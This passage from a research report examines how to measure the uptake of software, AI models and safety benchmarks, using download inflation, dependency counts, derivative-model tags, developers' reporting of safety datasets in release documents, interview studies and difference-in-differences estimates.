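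Shen and Sood filtered out known bots to count only "human" downloads, but their fake downloads still appeared in the count. The filter checks which program made the request, and their script used an ordinary installer. Anyone could inflate a count the same way.

The added downloads didn't lead to more real ones, or to more activity on the packages' GitHub pages. The experiment could rule out a large effect on average downloads but not a modest one. PyPI doesn't show download counts on its project pages, so many people choosing a package wouldn't have seen the higher number. The results might differ on Hugging Face, where visitors can see the counts and sort models by them.

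### AI agents that reinstall packages

AI coding agents could raise download counts because they often work in temporary environments that disappear when a task ends, so they may install the same packages again for the next task. If one researcher gives an agent 50 tasks in a day, each in a new environment, a library could gain 50 downloads without gaining a user. Those downloads may reflect 50 real runs of the library, but they aren't comparable with downloads from people who installed it once.

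Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne, in *Data deep dive #1*, looked for signs of this in the PyPI downloads of 40 popular data science libraries. Downloads grew by an average of 2.4% a month in the 16 months before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and by 5.4% a month in the 16 months after. Those rates compound to about 33% and 88% a year.

They then compared the libraries with the packages that programmers use to connect to AI models from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. After removing long-term trends, they found that the average correlation between the two groups' weekly downloads rose from 0.18 in the period after ChatGPT's release to 0.37 in the period after Claude Code's. The 0.37 is probably too high, because they also give it as the average for the most strongly correlated of their four categories of library, and give only 0.19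 for the weakest.

Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne acknowledge that this doesn't prove agents caused the growth. The connecting packages are a rough measure of agent use, since programmers also use them to build chatbots and other products. Automated builds that install both kinds of package would make their downloads rise and fall together even if no agent installed anything. People may also be starting more data science projects because AI has made them easier, which would be real growth in use.

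Downloads of coding agents show how quickly machine traffic can change a total. Amplifying's *npm downloads* tracks these agents on npm. OpenAI's Codex normally had about 1 million installs a day, but for one week from 30 April 2026 it had between 13 and 46 million a day before returning to its earlier level. Its busiest week had 130.5 million installs, about five months' worth at its usual rate. Amplifying attributes the burst to automated systems because it ended so suddenly, but has no direct evidence of what made the requests.

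Counts can also fall while use grows. Claude Code's weekly npm downloads dropped from about 13 million to 8 million in late April 2026, when Anthropic began recommending other ways to install it. Amplifying concludes that users had switched to those methods. The timing makes this likely, but Amplifying has no data on installs through them.

Registry operators also attribute some of the growth in traffic to AI. Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Join Linux Foundation Working Group to Address Machine-Generated Traffic* quotes a ZDNet report that lists AI systems alongside software builds and CI as sources of traffic. Fox estimates that open-source registries served 10 trillion downloads in 2025, but the report gives no figure for AI's share.

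Nobody appears to have measured what share of downloads comes from agents, so claims about how much agents inflate the count for a particular artifact are still conjecture. PyPI's log records which installer made a request, but a request from an agent running pip looks much like one from a person running it. Measuring the share would require agents to identify themselves when they install packages, or their developers to publish how often their agents install packages.

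## Dependent software and derivative models

A registry's log records that a machine requested a package, but seldom shows whether anyone wanted it. Dependents are stronger evidence, because a project becomes a dependent only when its developers add the package's name to its files or let a program add it.

### How to find a project's dependents

A project can name the packages it needs in a package file, which tells an installer what to fetch, and in its code. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) gives the package-file example "pandas<2.0", which requests a version of the Python data library pandas older than 2.0. In code, "import numpy as np" loads the library NumPy.

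GitHub reads package files, then works out which repository produces each package, as GitHub's *Secure at every step* (2020) explains. World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public code histories, searches every version of a file for import statements. According to the paper *World of Code* (2020), it stores a date with each list of imports, so researchers can see when a project started to use a library.

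Dependents can be direct or indirect. If a laboratory's code imports scikit-learn, which needs joblib, the laboratory's project is a direct dependent of scikit-learn and an indirect dependent of joblib, even if nobody there knows about joblib. Many projects have a lock file, which records the exact version of everything the installer fetched, including indirect dependencies. GitHub reads lock files as well as package files. Twist and Zhang ignored lock files because they contain so many packages that a project never uses explicitly. Including lock files can therefore make a count of dependents much higher.

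Some registries record dependencies between packages. Schueller, Wachs and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving collaboration, dependencies, and use in the Rust Open Source Software ecosystem*, took their dependency data from the registry for the programming language Rust. They found repository links for 74,829 packages, but only 51,657 of the links were distinct, because one repository can hold several packages. Adding up the dependents of each package would therefore count a project twice if it depended on two packages from the same repository.

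A dependency involves more commitment than a download, because the project's developers have to keep their code working when the package changes and rewrite the code that uses the package if they replace it. A project whose automated builds fetch a package 1,000 times a month may add 1,000 downloads, but it still counts as one dependent. Mockus considers dependents harder to inflate than stars or citations, which people can ask for, though he notes that trivial dependencies can still raise the count.

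### Linking World of Code to papers

Mockus connected World of Code to two databases of papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. He started with 18,247 repositories from SciCat, a collection that researchers built by using a language model to pick out scientific projects and then curating the results. He looked for repositories that cite papers, and for papers that name repositories in their abstracts, on their web pages or in the passages around their references. He also counted the projects anywhere in World of Code that directly depend on each repository.

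Only 2,025 of the repositories (11%) had any dependents. This figure required a correction because the first match was case-sensitive and silently dropped 8,115 repositories. Converting every name to lower case restored them.

The papers cited by the most science repositories are mainly about workflow and packaging tools. Fifty-five repositories cite the paper on nf-core, a collection of standard bioinformatics pipelines, while only 29 cite the paper on SAMtools, a program for handling DNA sequence data, even though the SAMtools paper has far more citations in the scholarly literature (53,220 compared with 2,297). Mockus attributes this to many projects adopting a workflow tool wholesale, each in a new repository, and then running programs such as SAMtools through it.

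General machine-learning and data libraries rank near the top by number of dependents, as does circl, the cryptography library with only 150 stars, the fewest of the nine libraries in Mockus's table. TensorFlow.js, which runs machine-learning models in web browsers, has the second-most stars in the table, at 25,422, but only 790 dependents.

Some of Circl's 9,459 dependents may rely on it only indirectly, because it is written in Go, and Go's package files can list indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. The dependents also come from all public software, not only from science. Mockus uses them as a proxy, assuming that software so many projects rely on also supports a lot of research. That is plausible for PyTorch, but less so for a cryptography library like Circl.

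The ranking also leaves out many well-known research tools. Mockus matched 952 tools from the Softcite corpus by name in World of Code, but only 108 of them (11.3%) were among his 18,247 repositories. The missing tools include limma, a widely used package for analysing gene activity.

### Dependents compared with stars and citations

The number of dependents had about the same rank correlation with forks (0.33) as with stars (0.36). The correlation with stars was also modest within the natural sciences (0.31) and within computer science (0.34), so differences between fields don't explain why it is modest overall.

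The correlation with citations depended on how Mockus matched repositories to papers.

| How repositories were matched to papers | Repositories | Rank correlation between dependents and citations |
|---|---|---|
| A paper names the repository | 137 | 0.05 |
| The same, with extra links from CZ Software Mentions | 441 | 0.14 |
| The repository declares a DOI for itself | 1,067 | 0.13 |
| CRAN or conda packages, matched mostly through declared DOIs | 3,467 | 0.14 |
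| Software from the Journal of Open Source Software, matched to its own paper | 473 | 0.35 |

Mockus treats the gap between 0.05 and 0.13 as the study's main warning. Both ways of matching are reasonable, but they would have led to different conclusions. An analyst who used only the match that gave 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.20) could have concluded that dependents and citations are unrelated, while one who used only the match that gave 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) would have concluded that they are weakly related.

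The warning is somewhat overstated. Mockus writes that the correlation changes sign, but both estimates are positive and their intervals overlap, so the small first sample could account for the whole difference. His follow-up supports this reading. Adding links from CZ Software Mentions tripled the sample and raised the correlation to 0.14, and he concluded that the earlier sample had been too small to detect the relationship. A correlation of 0.13 is still very weak. Of two random repositories, the one with more citations will also have more dependents about 54 times in 100, compared with 62 for the one with more stars.

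The result for the Journal of Open Source Software may matter more. Each of its papers announces one piece of software and gives its repository, so a paper is unlikely to be matched to the wrong software. The correlation is about as strong as the one with stars. Mockus attributes the higher figure to these direct links. If he is right, poor matching makes the relationship look weaker elsewhere than it is. But the journal publishes a particular kind of paper, which could also explain some of the difference.

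Mockus's links recovered none of the 65 Softcite cases, which is direct evidence that the matching is poor. Each case is a paper that mentions open-source software and was in the OpenAlex data he searched. With none recovered out of 65, links of this kind probably recover less than about 5% of such papers. Many of the tools were in World of Code, so gaps in its coverage weren't the main problem. Softcite's annotators read methods sections, whereas Mockus's links came mostly from abstracts, web pages and reference lists.

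Matching a software mention to the right repository is also difficult. Mockus compared two methods of linking the same mentions in CZ Software Mentions to repositories, and only 30.5% of the links from one method also appeared in the other. These failures affect the correlations with citations but not the dependency counts, which don't use papers. The error rate of the dependency counts is unknown because nobody has checked them against a hand-made benchmark.

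### Central packages that papers rarely mention

Dependency data can also reveal software that supports a lot of research without being mentioned in the papers. In *Biomedical Open Source Software*, Brown, Druskat and colleagues (2024) combined CZ Software Mentions with dependency records for PyPI, CRAN and Bioconductor, a registry of R packages for biology. For each package that a biomedical paper mentioned, they found the packages it depends on, then the packages those depend on, and so on.

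They ranked the packages by Katz centrality, which gives a package credit for the papers that mention it and for the packages that depend on it. In a simple form,

score = 1 + α × (total score of the papers and packages that point to it),

where α is a fraction that makes the credit shrink at each step. Suppose α is 0.1 and 100 papers, each with a score of 1, mention a plotting package. The plotting package scores 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. A helper package that it needs, but that no paper mentions, scores 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1. A package with no mentions and no dependents scores 1.

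Isoband, an R package that calculates contour lines, had no mentions in the 2.4 million papers, yet was more central than 99% of the packages. Two other R packages, vctrs and withr, had the same centrality score as isoband and two mentions each. Tifffile, a Python package for reading image files, had four mentions and appears to have a single developer. Of the PyPI packages in the network, 14% had no mentions and were included only because other packages depended on them. The share was 11% for CRAN and 5% for Bioconductor.

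Brown and colleagues' examples of packages with many mentions but low centrality are less convincing. GSVA, which analyses gene activity, had 2,937 mentions but a centrality below the median, even though mentions are supposed to raise centrality. The RNA alignment tool tophat had only 2.6 times as many mentions as GSVA but about 110 times its centrality. An error in the network may have separated GSVA from the papers that mention it. The data contain other such errors, including a link from tophat to an unrelated Python package of the same name.

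A high score doesn't prove that a package's code ran in any particular study. Brown and colleagues used the latest release of every package, although many papers would have relied on older versions with different dependencies. They also warn that testing tools may look too important in communities that emphasize tests more, such as Python's.

### Counting derivative models

The closest equivalent to dependent software for AI models is the derivative model. On Hugging Face, the base_model tag on an adapted model identifies its parent by organisation and model name. Analysts count a model's derivatives by searching for tags that identify that model.

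*The ATOM Report* counts a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its parent is a model the report tracks. It leaves out copies converted to GGUF or to MLX, another format for running models on a user's own computer, because people upload so many of these for small, popular models. By these rules, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Meta's Llama models for 11%.

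The filter failed in June 2024, when spam models with at least six downloads caused a spike in the data. A script can download a file six times in seconds, so the threshold is easy to meet. The spam also casts doubt on the report's claim that Qwen's lead as a base model began that month, particularly because Meta's share peaked at 44% two months later. Qwen's much larger lead in 2026 doesn't depend on the June 2024 data.

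When tags are missing, a count of derivative models based only on tags will tend to be too low, and the undercount may be larger for some models than for others. Hugging Face's own information often omits which model another was derived from, so *Economies of Open Intelligence* used paid annotators to record this for the most downloaded models.

Leaving out converted copies also hides real use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that lmstudio-community, a group that publishes converted models, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Analysts can credit such downloads either to the group that converted the model or to the original developer. The study treats both choices as valid and credits the original developer in some of its analyses.

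Making a derivative usually takes more work than downloading a model, but a count of derivatives gives each one the same weight. A student's exercise with six downloads counts as much as a model that thousands of people use. Weighting derivatives by downloads would distinguish the two but bring back the problems with download counts.

### Uses that dependency counts miss or exaggerate

GitHub identifies dependents only among public repositories, so its count excludes companies that build products on a library in private code and laboratories that use the library but never publish their analysis scripts.

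Developers can also copy a library's files into their own project without declaring a dependency. A group using World of Code compared how often this happened in several package ecosystems in 2016. Copying was most common in npm, where developers often copied in libraries such as jQuery. The group had expected less copying where declaring dependencies was easy, and npm has a modern system for this. Other tools can find some of these copies. *FAIRSECO* (Deekshitha, Farshidi and colleagues, 2024) uses SearchSECO, a program that computes a short code, or hash, for each function and looks for the same hash in other projects.

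Some declared dependencies aren't used. Developers may leave a package in the list after deleting the code that needed it. Schueller and colleagues inspected loops in the Rust data, such as two packages that depend on each other. Most came from unnecessary dependencies or from fake packages people made to test how dependencies work.

Project templates can inflate counts of dependents. If 300 students start public projects from the same course template, every package in its list may gain 300 dependents, although only the teacher chose the packages. World of Code can group projects that share part of their history, such as ordinary forks. But a project made from a template usually starts a new history, so this method would miss it. Many small projects with identical package lists are a sign of a shared template.

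### Dependencies chosen by coding agents

Coding agents can add packages too, and a dependent created this way may be weak evidence of any developer's preferences. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of agents. From December 2025 to April 2026, they found 315,426 projects with at least one commit by an agent. Mockus took the rise in agents' share of commits from this census.

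The census probably understates how much developers use agents. Khosravani and Mockus looked for agents' own accounts, configuration files, signatures in commit messages and tags added to developers' names. Searching for Claude Code's account alone found 28,154 commits in data up to November 2025. Adding message signatures raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. However, hand checks of the most recent data found that about 10% of the signature matches were false.

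Some agents leave hardly any trace in commits. The census found only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, although another dataset contains 814,522 of its pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Merging a pull request can remove the agent's name from the final commit. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), which checked 22,854 popular repositories for instructions written for agents, also notes that commit markers capture only part of AI-assisted work.

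The census doesn't record which packages agents chose. Twist and Zhang provide some evidence from 26,760 pull requests by five agents. In 29.5% of them, the agent imported at least one library, but only 345 (1.3%) added a new package to the project's dependency list. Maintainers accepted 198 of these. Agents working on established projects therefore seem to use mostly what is already there and to give packages few new dependents.

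New projects may be different because every package has to be chosen from the start. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 dependencies, about six each, and a few that created whole projects contributed much of the variety. Twist and Zhang studied only repositories with more than 100 stars, which probably include few brand-new projects. Khosravani and Mockus sampled 28 projects that used the agent OpenHands and found that 19 had adopted it within 30 days of being created.

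Agents might also choose the same few familiar libraries for new projects, which would inflate the counts of already popular packages. Twist and Zhang found little sign of this, since the 2,128 additions covered 1,119 different packages. But they didn't measure whether developers would have chosen the same packages.

Researchers could investigate this with World of Code's dated imports. They could compare the dependents a library gained before agents spread in 2025 with those it gained later, and check the commits that added the library for agents' signatures. A signature would be good evidence that an agent was involved, but the lack of one wouldn't show that a person chose the library.

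## What model developers and benchmark authors report

Dependency counts cover software, so they miss most datasets used to test AI models. Such a dataset can matter a great deal if a developer runs it before deciding whether to release a model. The best public evidence of this use is the release document, meaning the technical report, blog post, model card or system card that a developer publishes with a new model.

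A score in a release document is more direct evidence of a dataset's use than a citation in a paper, because someone had to test the model the company was about to release on that dataset. Makers of safety datasets also usually hope to influence developers more than they hope to influence other academics.

Developers choose which results to publish, and release documents are partly advertising. Suppose a company tests a model on a bias dataset a week before launch and publishes a good score. Readers of the release document can't tell whether the company would have delayed the launch over a bad score or launched anyway and left the score out. In the first case the dataset was part of the launch decision, and in the second it only provided publicity.

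According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when making highly consequential decisions about releases. OpenAI stated that it uses the safety evaluations in its system cards "as one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. However, the company was responding to claims that it didn't take safety seriously, so it had a reason to stress the importance of these evaluations. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One interviewee, from a for-profit developer, said that social impact evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required.

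### The count from July 2024

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, compared the available safety datasets with the ones developers reported using. They found 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, on topics from social bias to power-seeking by AI models. They then read the documents for the 29 releases that included the 50 highest-ranked language models on a popular leaderboard as of 25 July 2024.

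Only 14 of the open safety datasets appeared in any of the 29 releases, and 6 of the 14 appeared in just one. Sixteen releases included at least some numerical safety results, and the other 13 had none. The table lists the datasets that appeared most often and their use in nine benchmark suites (collections of tests that are run together).

| Dataset | What it tests | Releases (of 29) | Suites (of 9) |
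|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (2022) | Repeating common human falsehoods | 8 | 4 |
| BBQ (2022) | Social bias in answers to questions | 6 | 3 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (2022) | Responses to attempts to provoke harmful output | 3 | 2 or fewer |
| ToxiGen (2022) | Toxic text completions | 3 | 2 or fewer |
| RealToxicityPrompts (2020) | Toxic text completions | 3 | 3 |

These five datasets account for 23 appearances. Six others appeared once each and the remaining three appeared two or three times each, so the total is between 35 and 38. TruthfulQA and BBQ together accounted for 14 appearances, or nearly 40% of the total. Google's Gemma 2 release alone accounted for 7, about a fifth.

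Comparing 14 with 144 exaggerates how many datasets developers neglected, because the review includes datasets published up to five months after the date of the leaderboard, and some of the 29 models were older than the leaderboard. Only 85 of the datasets existed by the end of 2023. Developers had used at most 14 of those, or about a sixth, compared with a tenth of the full list. That is still a small share, and the five most popular datasets were all from 2022 or earlier.

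TruthfulQA also shows that people may use a dataset for a purpose its maker did not intend. Röttger and colleagues note that developers often presented it as a test of capability. Its eight appearances are good evidence that developers ran it, but not that they used it to judge safety each time. The count of 16 releases with safety results has the same problem, because it includes every release with a score on an open safety dataset, even if the only one was TruthfulQA and the developer presented it as a test of capability.

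### Release documents in 2025 and 2026

The most recent systematic count is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which records whether the developers of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, reported results on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. For most combinations of model and benchmark, they reported none. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether users can trick a model into answering harmful requests. By contrast, almost all the developers reported results on the main capability benchmarks.

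Stanford HAI used a fixed list of nine benchmarks that didn't include TruthfulQA, so its count can't show whether TruthfulQA has kept its lead. A developer who reported ten safety datasets that weren't on the list would have had an empty column. Röttger and colleagues instead recorded every open safety dataset they found in a release. BBQ is the only one of the five 2024 favourites on the newer list, and most of the other benchmarks on that list date from 2024.

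System cards from 2026 contain both outside tests and the developers' own. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym as tests of cyber ability. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported how the model responded to prompts about the company's usage policy, and had updated its tests of longer conversations to reflect new kinds of misuse. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports the company's own investigations of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Many of these tests address risks that the tests popular in 2024 don't cover, so a developer could have good reasons to stop reporting an old dataset on toxic text.

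Reporting on bias seems to have become less detailed, which would make BBQ appear less often, whatever its quality. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored 186 release reports from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some quarters had only a few models. One interviewee said that the political climate had led their organisation to downplay work on bias.

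More developers may now publish some kind of safety evaluation. In the 2024 count, 13 of the 29 releases had no safety results, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states that every major AI laboratory publishes a safety evaluation before deploying a new model. Safety sections can still be long without naming a dataset. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the model cards of downloadable models frequently rely on general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without explaining how the model was tested.

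Developers therefore continued to use a narrow range of shared safety datasets at least until the release of the models in Stanford HAI's count. It is unclear whether they still concentrate on the same older datasets. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 count for models released later in 2026, and the available system cards suggest that newer tests have become prominent, at least for cyber risks. Repeating the count with its original rules could also miss some of these newer tests, because Röttger and colleagues excluded datasets for models that generate code.

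### When a benchmark disappears

A missing score is hard to interpret. Almost every developer in Stanford HAI's count reported a score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or one of its variants. But *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, published in August 2026, found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The paper attributes many such gaps to saturation, where the best models all score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. It also mentions strategy, cost and positioning as possible reasons.

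A benchmark can therefore disappear from release documents after years of heavy use. If developers spent those years using it to improve their models, it may have changed their work more than a newer benchmark that appears in every document. A developer can also drop a benchmark because a new model did badly on it. Counting appearances would record both cases as a decline in use.

Counts can also give too much weight to agreement between developers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the main capability tables in five release reports from 2026, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. The rule assumes that a benchmark chosen independently by several developers is important evidence of capability. It sensibly excludes one-off choices, but developers read each other's reports.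 If one company publishes a score, its rivals may feel they have to publish theirs so that customers can compare the models. A benchmark might therefore appear in all five reports because one company chose it and the other four responded.

### Use by default

Many people who test a model on a dataset did not choose the dataset. An evaluation suite lets a user test a model on dozens of datasets with one program, and the suite's maintainers select which ones to include. Suppose the maintainers of a leaderboard add a dataset to their standard set and retest all 3,000 models. That one decision produces 3,000 runs and 3,000 published scores for the dataset, and perhaps thousands of downloads, though the people who submitted the models may never have heard of it.

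The nine suites in SafetyPrompts used 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which were in only one suite. Five of the 11 datasets in TrustLLM, for instance, were in no other suite. The suites therefore differed considerably in what they included, and a dataset's total use could depend on whether a popular suite contained it. ETHICS, XSTest and DoNotAnswer were each in three suites, but none was among the five datasets that developers reported most often in release documents. Röttger is the lead author of both XSTest and the SafetyPrompts review.

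Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a more recent suite, the Systemic Risk Index, to organise evidence on four risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, they describe how they picked the 19 public benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, and ran 1,188 questions and tasks from them on 18 models. They used each item in its original form, in four modified forms and in a simulated scenario. If every model received every version, the total was 1,188 × 6 × 18, or about 128,000 tests.

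Counting each combination of a benchmark and a model as one use gives 19 × 18 = 342 uses. These are real uses, since the models did answer the questions. But a single team chose all the benchmarks, so the count doesn't represent 342 independent judgments that the benchmarks are worth running. The team also used an average of only about 63 items from each benchmark.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from three widely used evaluation programs, public leaderboards and direct contributions, yet only 30 organisations supplied them. Combining repeated results left 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, an average of about 79 models per benchmark.

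For 98.2% of the pairs, the results came from only one party. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs involving benchmarks that test AI agents, but for only 0.8% of those involving safety benchmarks. Most public safety scores in this collection therefore came from outside testers. This is partly because Reuel, Chim and colleagues drew on evaluation programs and leaderboards, which are mainly tools for outside testing. Still, a safety dataset can have many public results without appearing in any developer's release document.

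Use by default still has some value. Maintainers may choose a dataset because they have examined it carefully, and a standard suite makes results easier to compare. Leaderboard scores can also lead developers to fix problems they would otherwise have ignored. But a measure of uptake should count decisions to use a dataset separately from runs. For each suite, it helps to ask who added the dataset, whether that person also made it, and whether users can easily leave it out. The evidence for a dataset is stronger when people add it to their own tests without it being a default than when they run it only because it came with a suite.

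### What benchmark developers know about use

People who make safety benchmarks often can't tell how others use them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark developers, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers had worked on topics such as mental health, bias and toxic language, and hoped their benchmarks would help people compare models, measure progress and hold companies accountable.

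Participants were often unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks for these purposes, or at all. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether other model developers or startups had adopted it. Hugging Face's download count would not have shown this. Even the two participants who had adapted or tested their benchmarks with real clients lacked feedback about wider use.

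The industry participants said their companies needed safety evaluations for important decisions but didn't use published benchmarks for this. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One participant thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety, because she had often found them to be of poor quality.

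Five interviews can show that these situations occur, but not how common they are. Li, Tang and colleagues found participants through their professional networks and social media, and their call for participants gave misinformation and hate speech as examples of unsafe behaviour. They may therefore have reached few people who build tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and companies seem more willing to include those tests in system cards. The study doesn't show that companies never use outside safety tests.

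### What benchmark users do with the scores

In an earlier study, *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against them. The interviews took place in September 2024, with eight people from research, eight from product work and three from policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few relied on a score alone to decide whether a model was good enough for a real task.

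Low scores had more influence than high ones, since a model might be dropped from a project for doing badly but usually needed further testing if it did well. One participant called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another described engineers working late to find out why a score had fallen, and sometimes undoing a change before a release. However, one software developer had never seen anyone base a decision to launch a product on a benchmark.

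These accounts are compatible, because a benchmark can lead engineers to fix or abandon a model without determining whether the finished product goes on sale. If a team undoes a harmful change because a score fell, the dataset has affected its work, even if the score is never published. This is probably closer to changed practice than a good result printed in a system card, but neither download counts nor mentions in the methods sections of academic papers would reveal it.

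The three groups also needed different things. In research, beating earlier methods on a benchmark could be enough to call a new method a success, and one participant said a paper that failed to do so wouldn't be published. People in product and policy work wanted tests that resembled how customers would use a model. One participant who built safety tests for a company found public benchmarks unsuitable because the company had its own definition of safety. Anthropic has published results from such tests, based on its own usage policy.

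The sample limits what these interviews can show. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through their contacts, recommendations from other participants, and posts on LinkedIn and X. They acknowledge that their conclusions apply less widely because 16 of the 19 participants were men. The participants included a nurse and a venture capitalist, so the findings aren't only about the companies that build leading models. Most of the discussion was about benchmarks in general, not safety datasets.

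Both studies rely on what people said about their own work. Participants may underestimate how much a benchmark influenced them, especially if they like to think they use careful judgment. People in industry may also overrate the internal tests they helped build, which outsiders can't examine. Both studies report that companies often prefer their own evaluations, but the two findings aren't entirely independent, because Li, Tang and colleagues designed their study partly in response to Hardy and colleagues. Interviews with several people from the same company, checked against dated records of test results and launch decisions, would be more convincing.

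### What stays inside companies

Release documents and interviews contain facts that no public counter records. Release documents can identify the company, the model and sometimes the version of the dataset, while interviews can reveal why someone rejected a dataset or why a bad score stopped a project.

But much of the evidence remains private. Of the 16 releases with safety results in the 2024 count, 11 used data that the developers hadn't disclosed. Three of these, Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3, reported results only on such data. Companies also rarely disclose which results they left out, what score would have delayed a launch, or what they changed after a test. Stanford HAI cautions that sparse reporting doesn't necessarily mean developers ignore safety, because they run internal evaluations but seldom disclose them in a comparable form.

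Companies' private tests may contain public data. Of the 59 open safety datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones. QHarm, for example, consists entirely of prompts from AnthropicHarmlessBase, so a count of uses by name would include QHarm but not AnthropicHarmlessBase. If companies build their tests the same way, a public dataset might affect every model a company releases without the dataset's maker knowing. Outsiders can't estimate how often this happens.

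Even when companies publish the results of an outside test, the credit can be incomplete. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, it added a note about the contribution of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, to one of its biological risk evaluations. Anyone counting outside contributors from the first version would have missed this contribution.

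## Testing whether an artifact changed research practice

Whether an artifact changed its users' work depends on what they would have done without the release, which even a complete list of users would not show. A release can lead to work that nobody would otherwise have done. It can also let people do the same work sooner or with fewer resources, or merely replace an alternative that would have served them equally well.

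Suppose 100 teams each publish a paper that uses a new library. Without it, 70 teams would have written their own code, 20 would have used a rival library, and 10 would not have produced their papers. A search of methods sections could find all 100 papers, but the library made only 10 of them possible. If writing the code would have taken three weeks per paper, the library also saved 70 × 3 = 210 weeks of work. If the rival was just as good, the library made no difference to the other 20 papers.

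The saved time may be the largest benefit, but it is easy to miss because authors may spend those weeks on other projects that never mention the library. The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. If nobody had released the library, one of the 70 groups might have published its own code a year later, and many of the others would then have used that.

Nobody can observe the 70/20/10 split directly. Users can say what they think they would have done without the release, but some won't know that a rival existed. A better estimate usually requires a comparison with people or topics that the release affected less.

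### Comparing changes over time

Suppose a library makes a certain kind of test easier, but only for groups that program in Python. Researchers count how many papers published before and after the release include the test.

| Groups | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the library | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Others | 9% | 21% | +12 points |
| Estimated effect | | | 8 points |

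Looking only at the exposed groups would credit the library with all 20 points. But the test also became more common among groups that couldn't use the library, so 12 of those points would probably have come anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (30 − 10) − (21 − 9) = 8 points.

The estimate is right only if the practice would have grown by the same number of points in both groups without the release. This assumption often fails for research artifacts because people tend to release them into fields that are already growing, and the groups best placed to use them may be growing fastest. If the test had been spreading by 4 points a year in the exposed groups and 2 points a year in the others, four more years at those rates would produce increases of 16 and 8 points. That would account for the whole 8-point difference and reduce the library's estimated effect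 to zero.

Researchers can check this assumption by comparing the two groups' trends in the years before the release. Similar trends make the assumption more believable, but something else may still have affected one group at the same time as the release.

The estimate also depends on what "the same growth" means. In the example, the practice grew 2.33-fold among the other groups. If it would have grown by the same proportion in the exposed groups without the library, it would have reached 23.3% there, and the effect would be 6.7 percentage points. The estimate would be too low if the comparison groups also benefited from the library, for instance by copying its methods into another language.

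### When access to cells and mice changed

The best-known studies of this kind come from biology, where outside events changed access to some research materials but not others. Furman and Stern (2006), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store, check and distribute cells and other living materials. Important materials are more likely to end up in these centres, so papers about them may be cited more even if the centre has no effect. Furman and Stern call this the selection effect and distinguish it from the marginal effect, which is the extra impact due to the centre itself.

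To separate the two, the researchers studied three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, a large centre in the United States. Two moved because their host institutions were short of money, and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs. They linked the materials to 127 articles that had first described them, and compared each with articles from the same journal and year.

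Even before the move, the 127 articles had nearly twice the citation rate of the comparison articles. In the main model, their rate rose by a further 135% afterwards. When the researchers allowed these articles to follow their own trend over time, the estimated increase fell to 46%. They found no significant upward trend before the move, although citations rose slightly two to three years beforehand. An increase therefore seems likely, but it's hard to say how large. Furman and Stern reached the same general conclusion in their 2011 published version.

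Other scientists could already get the materials from the laboratories that held them, so the study measures the effect of easier and more reliable access, not of a first release. The closest software equivalent might be moving a program from a professor's web page to a well-run package registry.

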